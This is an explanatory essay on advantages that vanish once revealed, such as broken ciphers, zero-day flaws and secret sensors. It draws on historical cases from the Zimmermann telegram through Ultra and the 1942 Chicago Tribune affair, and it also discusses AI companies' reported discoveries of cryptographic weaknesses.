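# Advantages that vanish once revealed and the pressure to exploit them quickly

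## What kind of advantage disappears when it is revealed?

In war, espionage and computer security, one side sometimes has an advantage that works only while the other side doesn't know about it. For example, an intelligence service may be able to read a foreign government's coded messages, but that government can change its codes as soon as it finds out. Similarly, a hacker may know of a flaw that a program's maker has missed. Deciding what to do with such an advantage is difficult because using it tends to reveal it.

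The US Navy faced this problem during the Second World War. Its codebreakers were reading the radio orders that German headquarters sent to its submarines, the U-boats, and learned that a tanker submarine would refuel several others in a remote part of the South Atlantic. An ambush there would protect a good deal of shipping, but it would also make the Germans wonder how anyone had found the spot, and each further ambush would make them more likely to change their cipher. *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977) gives British, German and American accounts of the story ("Ultra" was the security marking on such intelligence, and later its popular name). Kenneth Knowles, who ran the US fleet's tracking of U-boats, recalled that the Navy attacked with only a doubtful aircraft sighting and a partial radio bearing to explain how it knew the location. His British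 counterpart signalled back, "Too true to be good". Knowles remembered the attack sinking the tanker and two other boats. A German commander who escaped questioned the security of his side's communications, but his superiors trusted their cipher and did not pursue the matter.

The ability to read those orders was a perishable advantage, meaning one that its holder loses, wholly or in large part, once the other side learns of it. Most military strength doesn't depend on secrecy in this way. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, point out that a new tank or missile still works after an opponent has heard of it. They call a capability "clandestine" if it may not work at all once the opponent knows. In the 1960s, for example, the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their boats quieter. A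 spy ring told the Soviets anyway, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability.

Whether an advantage disappears when it is revealed depends largely on how hard it is to counter once known. An enemy who knows where a tank division is must still find the guns or aircraft to stop it. A navy that learns its cipher has been broken has already done the hardest part of the repair, because it kept using the cipher in the belief that it was safe.

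### Ciphers, flaws and patches

A cipher is a fixed procedure for turning a readable message into an unreadable one and back again. The key is a secret value that determines how the procedure runs on a given occasion. A simple cipher replaces each letter with the one a certain number of places later in the alphabet, and that number is the key. With a key of three, ATTACK becomes DWWDFN. An eavesdropper who knows the procedure but not the key can try all 25 possibilities in a few minutes, so serious ciphers have vastly more keys. The National Research Council's *Glossary* (1996) notes that similar procedures underlie digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or a piece of software comes from whoever claims to have sent it.

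A cryptanalytic break is a method of reading encrypted messages, or forging signatures, without being given the key. Because a break is a method, it can still work after the key changes. The German navy's Enigma machine enciphered with three wheels chosen from a stock of eight, which allows 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 arrangements before counting the other settings. These settings were the key, and the Germans changed them every day, so the Allies had to work them out again each day. Beesly, who had been deputy head of the British submarine tracking room, put the resulting delay at zero to ten days in the first five months of 1943. Replacing the cipher itself could shut the codebreakers out for most of a year.

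In software, the equivalent of a weak cipher is a flaw, a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do things its maker never intended. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses the flaw to gain access or cause an effect. A patch is the maker's correction. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, so no patch exists. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) uses a slightly broader definition that covers any flaw for which nobody has publicly released a patch, including flaws the maker knows about and is still repairing. Ablon and Bogart also explain that attackers need zero-days for careful targets, because they can attack careless ones through old flaws that were never patched.

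### How the advantage ends

A perishable advantage can end because its use leaves evidence, someone leaks it, someone else finds it, or the target changes its system for unrelated reasons.

Knowles worried that using an advantage would leave evidence of it, but somebody has to receive that evidence and interpret it correctly. In June 1941 British decrypts helped the Royal Navy to devastate the German supply fleet. Russell (1980), in *Ultra and the Campaign Against the U-boats in World War II*, observes that the operation's success put the source at risk. The German naval staff held an inquiry, but blamed spies and chance. Hall (2017) makes a similar point about the common claim that a cyberweapon works only once, noting that the target has to detect the attack before anyone can patch the flaw. If the attack is detected, the holder may lose more than the advantage. The magazine War on the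 Rocks describes intruders who used a zero-day in Internet Explorer 8 against visitors to a web page popular with US Department of Energy staff. Others eventually discovered the operation and made the flaw public, and the damage that followed was much broader than the original intrusion.

A leak can reveal an advantage even when nobody uses it. On 7 June 1942, just after the Battle of Midway, the *Chicago Tribune* printed a story about the Japanese fleet that alarmed the US government, which had broken Japanese codes. According to the National Security Archive (2017), the value of that break depended on Japan neither discovering it nor changing the codes. Holders can also reveal an advantage through their own carelessness. German codebreakers were reading Allied convoy signals well into 1943, until a German message to the U-boats mentioned what they had learned that way. The Allies, who were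 reading the U-boats' messages, changed their codes, and from 1 June the German codebreakers could read almost nothing.

Rediscovery, when a second party independently finds what someone already holds, is harder for the first holder to notice. It doesn't necessarily end the advantage, since both holders may keep quiet. But the first holder no longer controls when the secret comes out, and usually can't know that. In December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) dates both sets of findings to "recent months". Even if the two companies found different weaknesses, neither could have counted on searching alone for long.

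An advantage can also be lost by chance, without anyone discovering it. Programmers often rewrite old code, and Threatpost, reporting on Ablon and Bogart's study, describes flaws that disappear in these revisions without anyone having noticed them. Something similar may have happened to the Allies early in 1942, when the Atlantic U-boats moved to a new cipher, Triton, that the codebreakers could not read until December. The historian Jürgen Rohwer attributes the move mainly to the growth in radio traffic. The navy's daily average of U-boat radio messages had risen from 192 in 1939 to 1,200 in 1942, and it needed separate ciphers so that fewer messages shared the same settings. Russell is less sure, and doubts that everyone on the German staff had believed the inquiry of 1941.

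The damage to the Allies is easier to establish than the motive. U-boats intercepted 4% of North Atlantic convoys in the summer of 1941, when the Allies were reading their cipher without delay, and 18% in the rest of that year, when decrypts came a little late. In the second half of 1942, when the Allies had no decrypts of the Atlantic boats' orders, U-boats intercepted 34%. Rohwer counts only slightly more U-boats on the route than in late 1941, so the number of boats alone does not explain the rise. German codebreakers probably contributed to it, since they were reading more of the convoys' own signals by then.

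### What the holder keeps

Even that loss was partial. The Allies went on reading an older cipher, Hydra, which German vessels used when escorting U-boats in and out of port, and another that the German navy used for training in the Baltic. They knew roughly how many boats were at sea and how fast the fleet was growing, but they could no longer tell where the boats went.

A new cipher also doesn't protect messages already sent. If an eavesdropper recorded them, the old break still opens them, and so would a break that someone discovers years later. The value of reading them depends on how long their contents stay useful. Beesly reckoned that for steering convoys around U-boats, intelligence more than 48 hours old was usually good only as background. Such background could still help the Navy sink U-boats. *US Anti-Submarine CVE Task Groups and The Critical Refueling Rendezvous*, a US Navy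 history, follows U-572 and U-759, which had orders to refuel in mid-Atlantic in June 1943. The Navy was decrypting German messages too late to follow the boats day by day, but it traced them from the refuelling point to their patrol areas, where radio bearings narrowed the search. Aircraft sank U-759 in July and probably U-572 in August. The Navy read these messages late, under a cipher still in use, but the same reasoning applies to an archive. Diplomatic correspondence, medical records or the names of informants may stay sensitive for decades. The ability to forge signatures, however, is worth very little once everyone stops accepting those made under the old scheme.

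Software flaws disappear slowly because patches take time to reach users. According to *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, the maker may need days or weeks to write a patch, then has to test it for new flaws and distribute it, and every user then has to install it. Many users take months. Until they install it, a publicly known exploit still works on their machines, and some attackers plan on this. Flaws removed in a rewrite also persist in older versions that people keep running. *A Matter of Time*, an article on why cyberweapons are so short-lived, argues that how long one lasts depends partly on the defender's characteristics and the type of flaw. The same exploit can therefore stop working against a bank but still work against a small-town hospital.

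A technique for finding software flaws can stay useful after the flaws it uncovers are patched, because it may find the same mistakes in other programs. This is one reason to guard a technique more closely than any single result. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will not publish the methods behind their discoveries.

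### Four things a holder can do

The holder of a perishable advantage can save it, use it early, use it while hiding the source, or disclose it.

Saving an advantage keeps it for when it matters most, but it may be gone by then. In *Incorporating Perishability and Obsolescence into Cyberweapon Scheduling*, Lidestri (2022) distinguishes obsolescence, the risk that someone patches the flaw before the weapon is used, from perishability, which he defines more narrowly as the weapon's short life after use. The risk of obsolescence is a reason to strike early, while perishability is a reason to stockpile. Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev's model of timing expresses the same two risks as probabilities, called persistence and stealth. Lidestri examined four years of operating-system flaws and found that their lifetimes varied widely, so a planner cannot use the average to predict when a particular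 weapon will expire. While a government keeps a zero-day secret, everyone who runs the program also remains vulnerable to anyone else who finds it. This risk is central to the public debate over government stockpiles that Ablon and Bogart set out to inform.

A holder who uses the advantage early gets the benefit before chance or a rival can take it away, but gives up whatever the advantage would have been worth later. The holder may also give the target a working copy of the exploit.

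A holder can try to use an advantage without losing it by hiding the source behind a cover story, a false but believable explanation of how it knew. Knowles said that his section never used decrypts without some back-up evidence, usually a radio bearing or a sighting. When no cover story is available, the holder has to pass up the opportunity or risk exposing the source, as the Navy did with the tanker. Defensive use can also expose the source. Once the Germans were reading convoy signals, they grew suspicious of ships that changed course just as a new line of U-boats formed ahead of them.

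Disclosing a flaw gives up most or all of the advantage so that the flaw can be repaired. This makes sense when the holder's own side depends on the same cipher or program, and the US government has a standing procedure for weighing such cases, the vulnerabilities equities process. Disclosure is risky because it informs attackers as well as defenders before everyone has made the repair. Holders can reduce this risk by disclosing in stages. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government before the public, and Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that they have restricted access to the research. States sometimes reveal a capability to impress an adversary instead, and Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that they are more likely to do so when the adversary may be unable to respond.

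How these choices compare depends on what the holder has:

| Advantage | Does use reveal it? | Can the target respond? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher break | Reading does not; acting on the contents may | Yes, with a new cipher, though recorded messages stay readable | Months for one navy; longer for the internet |
| Zero-day | Often, since the exploit runs on the target's own machine | Yes, with a patch | Days or weeks to write the patch, often months to install it everywhere |
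| Secret sensor | Sensing does not; acting on it may | Often, by hiding better, as with quieter submarines | Quickly if a change of habit is enough, years if it takes new equipment |
| Unreleased AI model | Its results may hint at what it can do, seldom at how | Only in part: the target can fix what the model finds | One fix at a time; matching the model means building another |

The internet is slow to adopt new cryptography because so many separate systems have to change. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, a set of standards that resist quantum computers and use different mathematics from older public-key methods. Under pressure from the new findings, they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Other organizations may take longer, since these two companies are well funded and had early warning.

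The two companies have announced that their unreleased AI models can find weaknesses of this kind, and the models are still just as able to find them. In that respect a model is more like the tank division than the cipher break, although each weakness it finds loses its value once revealed. The announcement also gave something away, because any other laboratory now knows that there is something to look for.

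## What did governments lose when their codebreaking became public, 1917 to 1942?

British or American codebreaking became public at least five times between 1917 and 1942. In 1917 and 1927, the British government deliberately released decrypted messages to use them in political arguments. In the other cases, former officials or a newspaper revealed the secret for their own reasons. *The Room 40 Compromise*, an undated US National Security Agency (NSA) study declassified in 2012, concludes that revealing decrypts is "immensely damaging" to later intelligence work. Some of the five cases support that conclusion more strongly than others.

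### The Zimmermann telegram, 1917

In January 1917 Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a coded telegram to the German envoy in Mexico through the embassy in Washington. The envoy was to offer Mexico an alliance, money and German consent to retake Texas, New Mexico and Arizona if the United States entered the First World War. Room 40, the British navy's codebreaking section, intercepted the telegram and read all but a few passages.

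Britain wanted the Americans in the war, and the telegram was likely to help. But Admiral Reginald Hall, the director of naval intelligence, could not simply hand it over. *The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in an NSA journal, explains that Germany would change its codes if it learned that Britain had broken them, and that gaps in the text might make people think the telegram was forged. The Americans would also discover that Britain was reading their diplomatic traffic. Britain had cut Germany's Atlantic cable on the first day of the war, and the United States, still neutral, was sending coded German messages over its own line. GG Archives' *Prelude to War* adds that Room 40 picked up another copy from a Swedish cable, though the German officials who later retraced the telegram's path mentioned only the American cable.

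Hall found a way around these problems in Mexico. A diplomatic code was a book that replaced words and phrases with numbers, and the sender and receiver needed the same book. The telegram reached Washington in a recent code, number 0075. The envoy in Mexico had no copy of that book, so the German embassy in Washington sent the message on in code 13040, which German missions in Latin America had used since about 1907. Room 40 had already reconstructed most of 13040. Hall obtained this second version through a contact in the Mexico City telegraph office and used it to fill the gaps in his reading of the first. The second version also had a new date and heading, which would lead the Germans to look for a leak in Mexico. According to the US Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001*, the contact took a bribe, and the British were prepared to "sacrifice" the older code.

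The British government held the telegram for more than two weeks, in case the Americans declared war without it, and gave it to the American ambassador on 22 February. American officials then found the coded original in Western Union's files in Washington. A member of the American embassy staff in London deciphered it with a key from Room 40, so President Wilson could truthfully say that his own people had deciphered it. American newspapers printed the telegram on 1 March. The United States declared war little more than a month later, although submarine attacks on its ships would probably have brought it into the war eventually.

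The German report on the affair, dated 4 April 1917, shows how well the cover story worked. The investigators thought it improbable that the Americans had worked out code 13040, partly because the published text had no gaps, even in "Arizona", which had taken four code groups to spell. The published date was that of the Mexican copy, which seemed to show that code 0075 had not been compromised. The US secretary of state had also said that explaining the source would endanger lives. The investigators noted that the Washington embassy kept its codes in a cabinet whose combination had not changed since 1902, but decided that a traitor had most likely sold the text.

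Some officials in Berlin must have doubted their ciphers. The NSA study describes a "cipher crisis" in 1917, in which the German army tested the Foreign Office's main cipher and broke it. German diplomats arrived at the Paris peace conference in 1919 with a new system that the British could not read, and within a few years the British had stopped even collecting their messages. The study attributes this change to the publicity over the Zimmermann telegram. If that is right, the cover story only delayed the loss, but for long enough that Britain got what it wanted.

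### Room 40 in print, 1923 to 1927

In 1923 Winston Churchill, Britain's navy minister when the First World War began, published the first part of his history *The World Crisis*. He described how the Russians had recovered a German naval codebook from the wrecked cruiser *Magdeburg* in 1914 and given it to the British, who could then read the German fleet's signals. In Parliament, a minister stressed that the book was "in no sense official", and another member asked whether anyone had consulted the Admiralty before it was published (Hansard, 1923).

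Germany had already replaced its wartime codes by then, so the old source had no value left. The danger was that Germany would choose better codes next time. The historian David Kahn, in *The German Enigma Cipher Machine*, begins the story of Enigma with German embarrassment at these British memoirs. The dates of the early Enigma orders fit his account. Kenyon and Weierud (2019), in *Enigma G*, report that the German navy ordered ten prototypes on 1 December 1924, and Crypto Museum's *Enigma C* lists a further order for fifty in January 1926.

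But the German forces had wanted a cipher machine well before Churchill's memoirs. Taaks shows in *Scherbius and the Enigma* that the War Ministry commissioned one from the engineer Arthur Scherbius in 1917. Two seven-wheel models proved too unreliable in tests the next year, and in 1920 the navy was still interested but could not afford to pay for one. A small machine that the navy thought worth testing became available only in 1924, just after Germany had brought its hyperinflation under control. The smaller machine and the stable currency could explain the order even if British memoirs had no influence on it.

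Bird and Hines note in *In the Shadow of Ultra* that the German navy also learned during the war that the British had its codes. It had suspected this earlier, yet did not issue new signal books until the summer of 1917. Bird and Hines think the leaks of the 1920s added concrete evidence of how much the British had read and how easily. They discuss an official German study of 1934 that described the navy of 1915 as "practically playing with an open hand".

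Much of that evidence came from Hall. In August 1925 Amos Peaslee, an American lawyer, visited him in London. Peaslee's clients blamed German saboteurs for a huge explosion near New York in 1916, and he wanted proof. Hall, by then retired from the navy, showed him a private archive of more than 10,000 decrypts, then left for a shooting holiday in Scotland. Peaslee stayed in the house and chose 264 to copy. Accounts differ on whether Hall had permission, and the NSA study suggests that he obtained it only afterwards, if at all.

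Peaslee filed the decrypts with a claims commission in March 1927, and so gave them to the German government. When the Germans hinted that they would call the messages forgeries, Hall offered to have his old colleagues repeat the decryption from the original coded texts. The Germans then dropped the objection. Hall had now confirmed that the messages were obtained by codebreaking, after taking great trouble ten years earlier to make the Germans suspect a theft.

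On 28 March 1927, two weeks after Peaslee's first filing, the German army called a hasty meeting with Enigma's manufacturer to add what became the plugboard, a panel of cables that swapped pairs of letters before the wheels scrambled them. The army planned to use six cables, which could pair the 26 letters in about 100 billion ways. It also imposed wartime secrecy on a design that had been public until then. In May the Foreign Office began seeking offers for more equipment to print its own unbreakable keys.

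The NSA study presents both steps as direct results of the filing, but notes that this is an inference, because the captured German documents never mention the decrypts. The manufacturer had applied for a patent on a similar plugging arrangement in August 1926, and the Foreign Office had bought its first key-printing machine in 1925. Peaslee's evidence may therefore have sped up changes already under way. The new machines also did not keep everyone out, since Polish codebreakers broke the navy's first Enigma during the 1920s, according to the same study.

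### The Arcos affair and the one-time pad, 1927

The British government made a far more direct disclosure that May. On 12 May police raided Arcos, a Soviet trading company in London, looking for a stolen War Office document, but didn't find it. Hansard (1927) records a member of Parliament asking whether the document existed or was "merely a figment of the imagination". The minister would not say how long it had been missing.

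The government wanted to break off relations with Moscow and needed a better justification than the raid had produced. Ministers therefore quoted in Parliament from Soviet diplomatic telegrams that British codebreakers had read, and printed them in an official paper. Britain severed relations on 26 May. According to the NSA study, the Soviets immediately moved all their diplomatic messages to one-time pads, which ended Britain's success in reading them. The University of Warwick's *The ARCOS raid and the break in Anglo-Soviet relations, 1927* calls the publication "counter-productive" and also links it to the change of encryption. German codebreakers interrogated in 1945 still remembered the episode with amazement.

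A one-time pad is a list of random letters or digits, at least as long as the message, that only the sender and receiver have. The sender adds each letter of the message to the next letter on the pad, the receiver subtracts the pad's letters, and both destroy the page. For this arithmetic, they count A as 0, B as 1 and so on up to Z as 25, then start again from 0. With the pad XMCKLQ, the message ATTACK becomes XFVKNA.

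An eavesdropper who tried every possible pad on XFVKNA would find ATTACK, but he would also find RETIRE, using the pad GBCCWW, and every other six-letter text. There are 26⁶ = 308,915,776 possible pads, and each turns XFVKNA into a different text. Since all the pads are equally likely, the intercepted letters give him no reason to prefer one text to another. For a message of n letters, the chance of seeing a particular ciphertext is 1/26ⁿ whatever the message says, so seeing it doesn't change the probability of any message. The eavesdropper learns only the length, however fast his computer is.

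This holds only if the pad is random, secret and never used again. If a clerk enciphers two messages with the same page, subtracting one ciphertext from the other cancels the pad and leaves the difference between the two messages. A codebreaker can then guess a likely phrase in one message and check whether sensible words appear in the other. Even this is hard. *When Vodka Cracked the Code*, on the blog flyingpenguin, quotes the British codebreaker John Tiltman, whose colleagues found that some early Soviet pads had been used twice but could read hardly anything except a few highly standardized messages. In 1945 American codebreakers also solved pads that the Germans had printed by machine, because the machine's output was not random enough.

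Pads are also laborious because each message uses up an equal length of key. By January 1932 one of the German Foreign Office's machines had printed more than a million sheets. An embassy with a small staff and modest traffic can manage this, but a fleet at sea that sends hundreds of signals a day would struggle to distribute the pages. So some targets may be able to switch to perfectly secret pads after an exposure, while others can only buy a better machine.

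Arcos is the clearest of these cases because the British openly published the telegrams as their own intercepts, and the Soviets quickly responded with a specific remedy. Unlike in 1917, nobody had prepared a cover story, and the benefit was much smaller. Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin's government could have broken off relations without the telegrams, though its public case would have been weaker.

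### Yardley's book, 1931

A government can weigh what it will lose before it deliberately discloses its codebreaking. The United States had no such opportunity when Herbert Yardley, the former head of its Cipher Bureau, published *The American Black Chamber* on 1 June 1931. The bureau, a New York codebreaking office that the army and the State Department shared, had excelled at reading Japanese diplomatic messages, including those sent during the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, where the great powers negotiated limits on their fleets. It closed in October 1929 after the State Department withdrew its money. According to the NSA's *Herbert O. Yardley Collection*, Yardley was desperate for an income.

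*The Spy Who Exposed the Secrets of the Black Chamber*, a Smithsonian magazine article republished by the history site Bunk, reports Yardley's claim that his office had deciphered more than 45,000 foreign telegrams, but warns that he exaggerated his successes. Yardley's book became a bestseller in Japan, where the government bought more than 100 copies and sent them to its embassies and legations to encourage them to strengthen their codes. NSA's *Herbert Yardley* (2018) states that some other countries changed their codes because of the successes he claimed. No law allowed the US government to prosecute him, but Congress passed one in 1933, in time to stop a second book.

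Japan clearly reacted to Yardley's book, but its officials may already have known about the break. According to the Smithsonian account, Japan had already paid Yardley a $7,000 bribe, and the NSA found evidence of this only in the 1960s. The NSA itself is more cautious, referring to "claims" that he had worked for the Japanese. If he did sell them the secret, they had reason to change their codes before the book came out, and the book mainly added public embarrassment.

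The damage was also temporary. Yardley's old office had closed, but according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *1931* (2023), its files had gone to William Friedman at the army's new Signal Intelligence Service. So the United States still had people who could attack whatever Japan adopted next. By the Second World War, according to the National Security Archive, the Americans had broken two later Japanese diplomatic systems, which they called Red and Purple, as well as the main naval code, JN-25. But Nedved (2023) writes in *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley* that American and British codebreakers never trusted Yardley again.

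### The Chicago Tribune, 1942

In June 1942, a *Chicago Tribune* story about Midway put at risk the US Navy's ability to read JN-25, a Japanese naval code. The paper reported that the Navy had known of the Japanese plan in advance, and it described three Japanese forces in detail. According to a government memorandum in the National Security Archive (1942), the details came from a secret naval dispatch, and the same story ran in Washington, New York and San Francisco. The reporter, Stanley Johnston, did not write that anyone had broken a code, but readers could easily infer it. According to HistoryNet, Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, and his staff expected the Japanese to infer it and change their code, which could set the codebreakers back by years.

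The government convened a grand jury in Chicago to consider charges under the Espionage Act. Its case had weaknesses from the beginning. The head of press censorship considered the story borderline, and Johnston had never signed the full agreement requiring him to submit his work to naval censors, as other records at the National Security Archive show. A larger problem was that prosecutors would have to explain what harm the story had done, which they couldn't do without confirming the break.

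The proceedings drew attention to the secret. Time magazine pointed out in August that Japan already knew where its own ships had been, so the *Tribune* must have given away something else. The government would not say what, but a careful reader could have worked it out. The grand jury heard Johnston and his editor that month and declined to indict anyone. The historian Elliot Carlson, who went to court to open the jury's records, credits King with ending the matter. In an interview kept by the National Security Archive, he argues that King did not want to risk more publicity and a new Japanese code.

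Sources still disagree about whether Japan noticed. War History Online states flatly that the Japanese never discovered the break. The blog mile181 (2012) reports that they made a number of changes within weeks, though it also wrongly claims that the grand jury issued an indictment. The two accounts could both be right about the codes, because navies change codes routinely, and a change in the summer of 1942 would not show that anyone in Tokyo had read the *Tribune*. To establish that, historians would need a Japanese document connecting the two. The lasting blackout King feared did not happen, since the Americans continued to read Japanese naval messages, with interruptions, for the rest of the war.

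The *Tribune* case is strong evidence that exposure does not always destroy a source. Several large newspapers had printed the story and a national magazine had drawn attention to it, yet Japan went on using codes that the Americans could break. One reason may be that the news was harder for the target to get than in the earlier cases. Britain published the Soviet telegrams as part of a quarrel with the Soviet government, and Yardley's book was on sale in Tokyo, but in 1942 Japan had no embassy in Washington to send home press cuttings. A target that does receive the news may also misread it, as the German investigators did in 1917 even though they had the full text of their own telegram.

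King could not have relied on any of this in August 1942. The surest sign that Japan had understood the story would have been a new code, and by then Japan would have stopped using the one his codebreakers could read.

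## How was Ultra used without giving it away?

From June 1941 the British used the name Ultra for intelligence from the enemy's high-grade ciphers, especially Enigma. Their codebreakers worked at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London whose staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 at the start of 1944. At the peak the codebreakers were reading as many as 90,000 German messages a month, according to *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993). Harry Hinsley, who had worked at Bletchley Park and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, thought the Germans could have made their ciphers safe, though not easily, if they had confirmed their suspicions that the ciphers were being read.

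The secret could get out if someone who knew it talked or was captured, or if the Allies used the decrypts so successfully that the Germans worked out where the information came from.

### Who was allowed to know

Bletchley Park sent decrypts to commanders in the field through special liaison units, small teams attached to each headquarters with their own ciphers. An officer from the unit delivered each message by hand, waited for the commander or a named member of his staff to read it, then took it back and destroyed it. Macfilos' *Ultra secret sensationalist nonsense* (2021) quotes these rules from the memoir of F. W. Winterbotham, the air force officer who set up the units. Recipients could not repeat a message or send it on.

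The War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944), which Britain and the United States agreed on for the Pacific and Asia, limited who could read Ultra. It normally went no lower than the headquarters of an army, a force of several divisions. There it went to the commander, his chief of staff, their deputies and the senior intelligence and operations officers, plus anyone London or Washington had individually approved. An officer who changed jobs lost his access, and his superiors were supposed to avoid posting him anywhere he might be captured. Orders to lower units could not give the exact time or place of an enemy operation, or name a ship that the Allies knew of only from Ultra. Pilots, who might be shot down and questioned, were told only what reconnaissance could have discovered.

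Many people who used the intelligence never learned its origin. An account on the website Codes and Ciphers describes how reports presented each decrypt as the opinion of an unnamed "source", who might believe, for example, that a document came from a certain army group. The writer sometimes found this pretence "infantile", but it worked.

These precautions slowed the intelligence down. A US Army review, now in the NSA's records, describes a rule requiring army headquarters near the front to receive Ultra by one-time pad, in case the enemy overran them and captured a cipher machine. The same number of staff could handle at least three times as many messages by machine, and garbled pad messages were harder to correct. The rule dated from the fighting in North Africa. By 1944 the front in western Europe moved less suddenly, but forward headquarters still had to wait for messages they needed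 sooner than anyone else.

### Patrols that the enemy was meant to see

Limiting who knew about Ultra did not hide the results of acting on it, so the 1944 regulations forbade any attack on a target known from Ultra unless the Allies had also sent reconnaissance or arranged some other camouflage. Under the same regulations, "momentary tactical advantage" did not justify any risk to the source.

The British had already used this method against the ships that supplied General Erwin Rommel's army in North Africa. In June 1941 Bletchley Park broke an Italian machine cipher that carried messages about this shipping. Before attacking a ship, British commanders sent an aircraft or submarine to sight it, apparently by chance. The scout then radioed a sighting report for the Germans and Italians to intercept. Hinsley recalled that even when the planners knew of seventeen ships and were choosing which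 five to attack first, they had to arrange a sighting before attacking any of them. The enemy came to believe that Britain had 400 submarines in the area, when it had 25, and a large reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had three aircraft.

A simplified example shows why this was worth the trouble. Suppose ten convoys sail, and ordinary searching would find each one with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance of finding exactly k convoys is C(10,k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10,k) is the number of ways to choose k convoys from ten. This is 0.0000737 for eight convoys, 0.0000041 for nine and 0.0000001 for ten. The chance of finding at least eight by luck is therefore about 0.00008, or one in 13,000, so an Italian staff officer who saw it happen would have good reason to look for another explanation.

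Now suppose he has seen so many British patrols that he puts the probability of finding each convoy at 0.6. The three terms become 0.121, 0.040 and 0.006, and the total is about 0.17, or one in six. He now attributes the British finding the same eight convoys to moderately good luck.

How suspicious he becomes also depends on what he believed before. Say that he started with a 1% suspicion that his cipher was broken, and that with a broken cipher the British would find each convoy with probability 0.8. They would then find at least eight of ten with probability 0.68. Without the patrols, his suspicion should rise to

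0.01 × 0.68 / (0.01 × 0.68 + 0.99 × 0.00008) ≈ 0.99.

With the patrols, 0.17 replaces 0.00008 and his suspicion rises only to about 4%.

Without patrols, the British could still have looked innocent by attacking fewer convoys. At the original probability of 0.2, the chance of finding at least four of ten is 0.12, so four losses wouldn't have been very surprising. So in this example, the patrols let them attack about four more convoys for a similar level of suspicion. Real losses would have looked less incriminating than the example suggests, because convoys often used the same routes in the same weather and several might be found together by luck.

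In the Atlantic, the British first used Ultra to steer convoys around U-boats. This left no attack to explain, but the Germans could notice that they were finding fewer convoys even though they had more U-boats at sea. British pilots had instructions, if captured, to tell German interrogators that Allied radar could detect even a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away. The British also let captured U-boat men write home from prison camp. Hinsley remembered that the Germans believed the radar story, which was useful when the Allies began attacking U-boats at their refuelling points in 1943.

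### Why the Germans trusted Enigma

In late 1939 the Germans found decrypts of their own messages among captured Polish papers, which was evidence that Enigma was insecure. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, an NSA study of the affair, adds that they noticed unusually large salaries paid to two mathematics students. German specialists examined the machine and found a weakness in how operators sent the starting position for each message. They thought exploiting it would take a special machine or an enormous punched-card operation, and they doubted that the Poles had managed either. But the Poles had built such a machine. After changing the procedure in 1940 and raising the number of plugboard cables from six to ten, the Germans stopped worrying.

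In August 1943 an agent whom German military intelligence considered its best source in Washington warned that the Americans were reading the U-boats' orders. The naval staff called the report "very improbable" in its war diary but ordered a careful check. The navy also noticed that, for part of that month, Allied forces had turned up at every U-boat rendezvous. Investigators considered a broken cipher but again preferred to blame radar and treason.

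The most serious alarm came in March 1944, after the Allies sank two supply ships, *Charlotte Schliemann* and *Brake*, a month apart in the Indian Ocean. A U-boat commander who had seen *Brake* go down radioed, "Presumably provisionings have been systematically compromised," according to *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, by the US Navy's codebreaking section, OP-20-G. The section's analysts counted 48 major U-boat rendezvous between September 1943 and March 1944, and found that the U-boats had reported Allied forces at 21 of them. The analysts thought the Germans could accept this in most places because they believed Allied patrols were everywhere, but that this was harder to believe in the southern Indian Ocean. In terms of the convoy example, a chance meeting there was too unlikely for the cover to work.

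Within two days, German headquarters began sending emergency cipher instructions based on crew members' names. These would have kept out an enemy who had captured a list of keys, but not one who could work out the keys mathematically. The inquiry then concluded that the Allies could have found the ships by taking bearings on their radio signals and analysing the traffic.

An Allied mistake nearly upset this conclusion. On 30 March an American admiral broadcast a U-boat's estimated position, which came from a decrypt, in a cipher that the Germans could read. German headquarters asked the U-boat's commander whether anyone had seen him, and he knew of no sighting that could explain the estimate. But he had sent a radio message six days earlier, so the Germans could still suppose that the Allies had taken a bearing on it.

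Ratcliff, in *Search for Security*, blames flawed methods and a refusal to take obvious signs seriously. Secrecy inside the German services also made the evidence harder to assess. Under an order from Hitler, officials could know only what they needed for their own work. According to Meyer, the navy apparently never heard about the Polish decrypts, while the cipher office of the armed forces high command never heard about the agent in Washington. Investigators also did not learn how the Poles had decrypted the messages, because the Polish officers who talked had run the bureau but did not know the mathematics.

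German confidence was weaker by the end than these verdicts suggest. In 1944 a naval officer, Lieutenant Frowein, showed that he could recover an Enigma key if he knew or guessed 50 letters of a message. The navy ordered new wheels, but too late. Some army and air force staff had begun keeping their most sensitive messages off Enigma altogether. Meyer therefore questions the Allied doctrine that any enemy knowledge of a codebreaking success will destroy it. The Germans had known of the Polish success since 1939, yet Enigma stayed readable. He also points out that the Allies' continued success does not prove that their precautions caused it. Hinsley gave the precautions much of the credit, but also cited the Germans' failure to imagine machinery on the scale that Bletchley Park used.

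### What secrecy could not prevent, and what it cost

Careful use could not protect Ultra against routine improvements to German ciphers. The Triton cipher, which shut the codebreakers out of the Atlantic U-boats' messages from February to December 1942, used an Enigma with a fourth wheel. The extra wheel multiplied the possible starting positions by 26, to 456,976, and the machines at Bletchley Park were built to attack three wheels. Hinsley noted that the British were lucky that most of the U-boats were off the American coast for much of that period.

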